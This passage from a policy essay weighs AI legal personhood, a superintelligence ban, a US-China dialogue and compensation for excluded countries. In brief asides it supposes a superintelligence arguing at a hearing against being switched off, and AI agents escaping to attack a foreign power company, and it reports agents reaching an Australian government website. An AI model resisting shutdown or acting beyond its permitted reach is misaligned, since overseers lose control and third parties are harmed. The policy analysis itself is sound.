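The main danger of personhood is that it could shield owners from liability. Suppose the developer in the invented example puts its system into a separate legal person with $10 million, and the law makes only that person liable. The risk remains 1 in 1,000 and the possible harm remains $100 trillion, but the expected payment falls from $1 billion a year to $10,000. Companies can already attempt this with subsidiaries, and courts sometimes hold the parent liable anyway, but an AI person would give the developer a further argument that somebody else did it. A legislature could prevent the worst of this by keeping the developer liable as well and requiring the AI person to carry insurance. Personhood would then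 help mainly when no developer or owner can be found.

Alexander and colleagues distinguish the kind of personhood companies have, which the law creates, from the kind human beings have, which the law recognises. The second kind brings basic rights, including the rights to life and due process. A superintelligence might one day deserve these rights, but if it had them, a government that wanted to switch it off in an emergency might first have to give it a hearing, where it would probably argue its case very well.

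### A ban, and the countries that have no vote

A ban would require developers to show that superintelligence can be developed safely before they develop it. Williams, in *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race*, supports a public statement calling for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus on how to develop superintelligence safely and with democratic oversight. The signatories include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison term for developing superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

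This avoids the judgment-proof problem, because a prosecutor would not have to wait for harm or trace its cause. It also suits a risk that nobody can insure. Even Weil, who prefers liability to regulation, says that no rules short of a global ban on models above some level of ability could ensure the safety of arbitrarily capable AI.

A ban on superintelligence would have to define it before anyone had built one. A law could set a threshold for the computing power used in training, but developers keep finding ways to build more capable systems with less. Trout's fee scheme allows for this by having a government agency adjust the threshold as methods improve. People would also disagree about what counts as the consensus needed to lift the ban. If a few sceptics could block it, the ban might never end, and people could die of diseases that a superintelligence would have helped to cure. Williams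 replies that AI's benefits so far did not require a superintelligence, which is true but doesn't tell us what benefits a ban would prevent later.

The more serious weakness is that a national ban applies in only one country. If only the United States adopted one, a company elsewhere could build the system and Americans would still face the risk. An effective ban would need at least American and Chinese support. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China in September 2026, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel could be valuable fairly soon. If American AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese power company, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that the attack was accidental rather than an act of war.

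A dialogue between the United States and China falls far short of a ban, however, and it excludes every other country. OpenAI's agents reached an Australian government website, but a dialogue would not oblige either government to warn Australia. The two powers could also agree to accept a risk because they expected most of the benefits. A 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year might look tolerable to a government that hopes to lead the world economy. It would look much worse to Kenya or Bangladesh, whose people would face the same danger with a smaller share of the gains and no vote on whether to accept it.

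Some of the excluded countries have bargaining power. The Netherlands makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need, and Taiwan and South Korea make many of the chips, so all three could demand a seat before they continue to supply either side. Somalia has nothing similar to withhold, so it would depend on a wider forum. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons showed how easily a few powerful states can delay such a forum.

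Countries without a seat could at least have a claim to compensation. Weil suggests a treaty under which states, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's court judgments against AI companies, though he doubts that it is feasible. Extending it to smaller states would let a Kenyan family collect damages awarded by a Kenyan court from a company's assets in California. The nuclear industry has an international convention whose members contribute to a shared fund for large accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the fund would contribute up to about $57 million for an accident in the United States.
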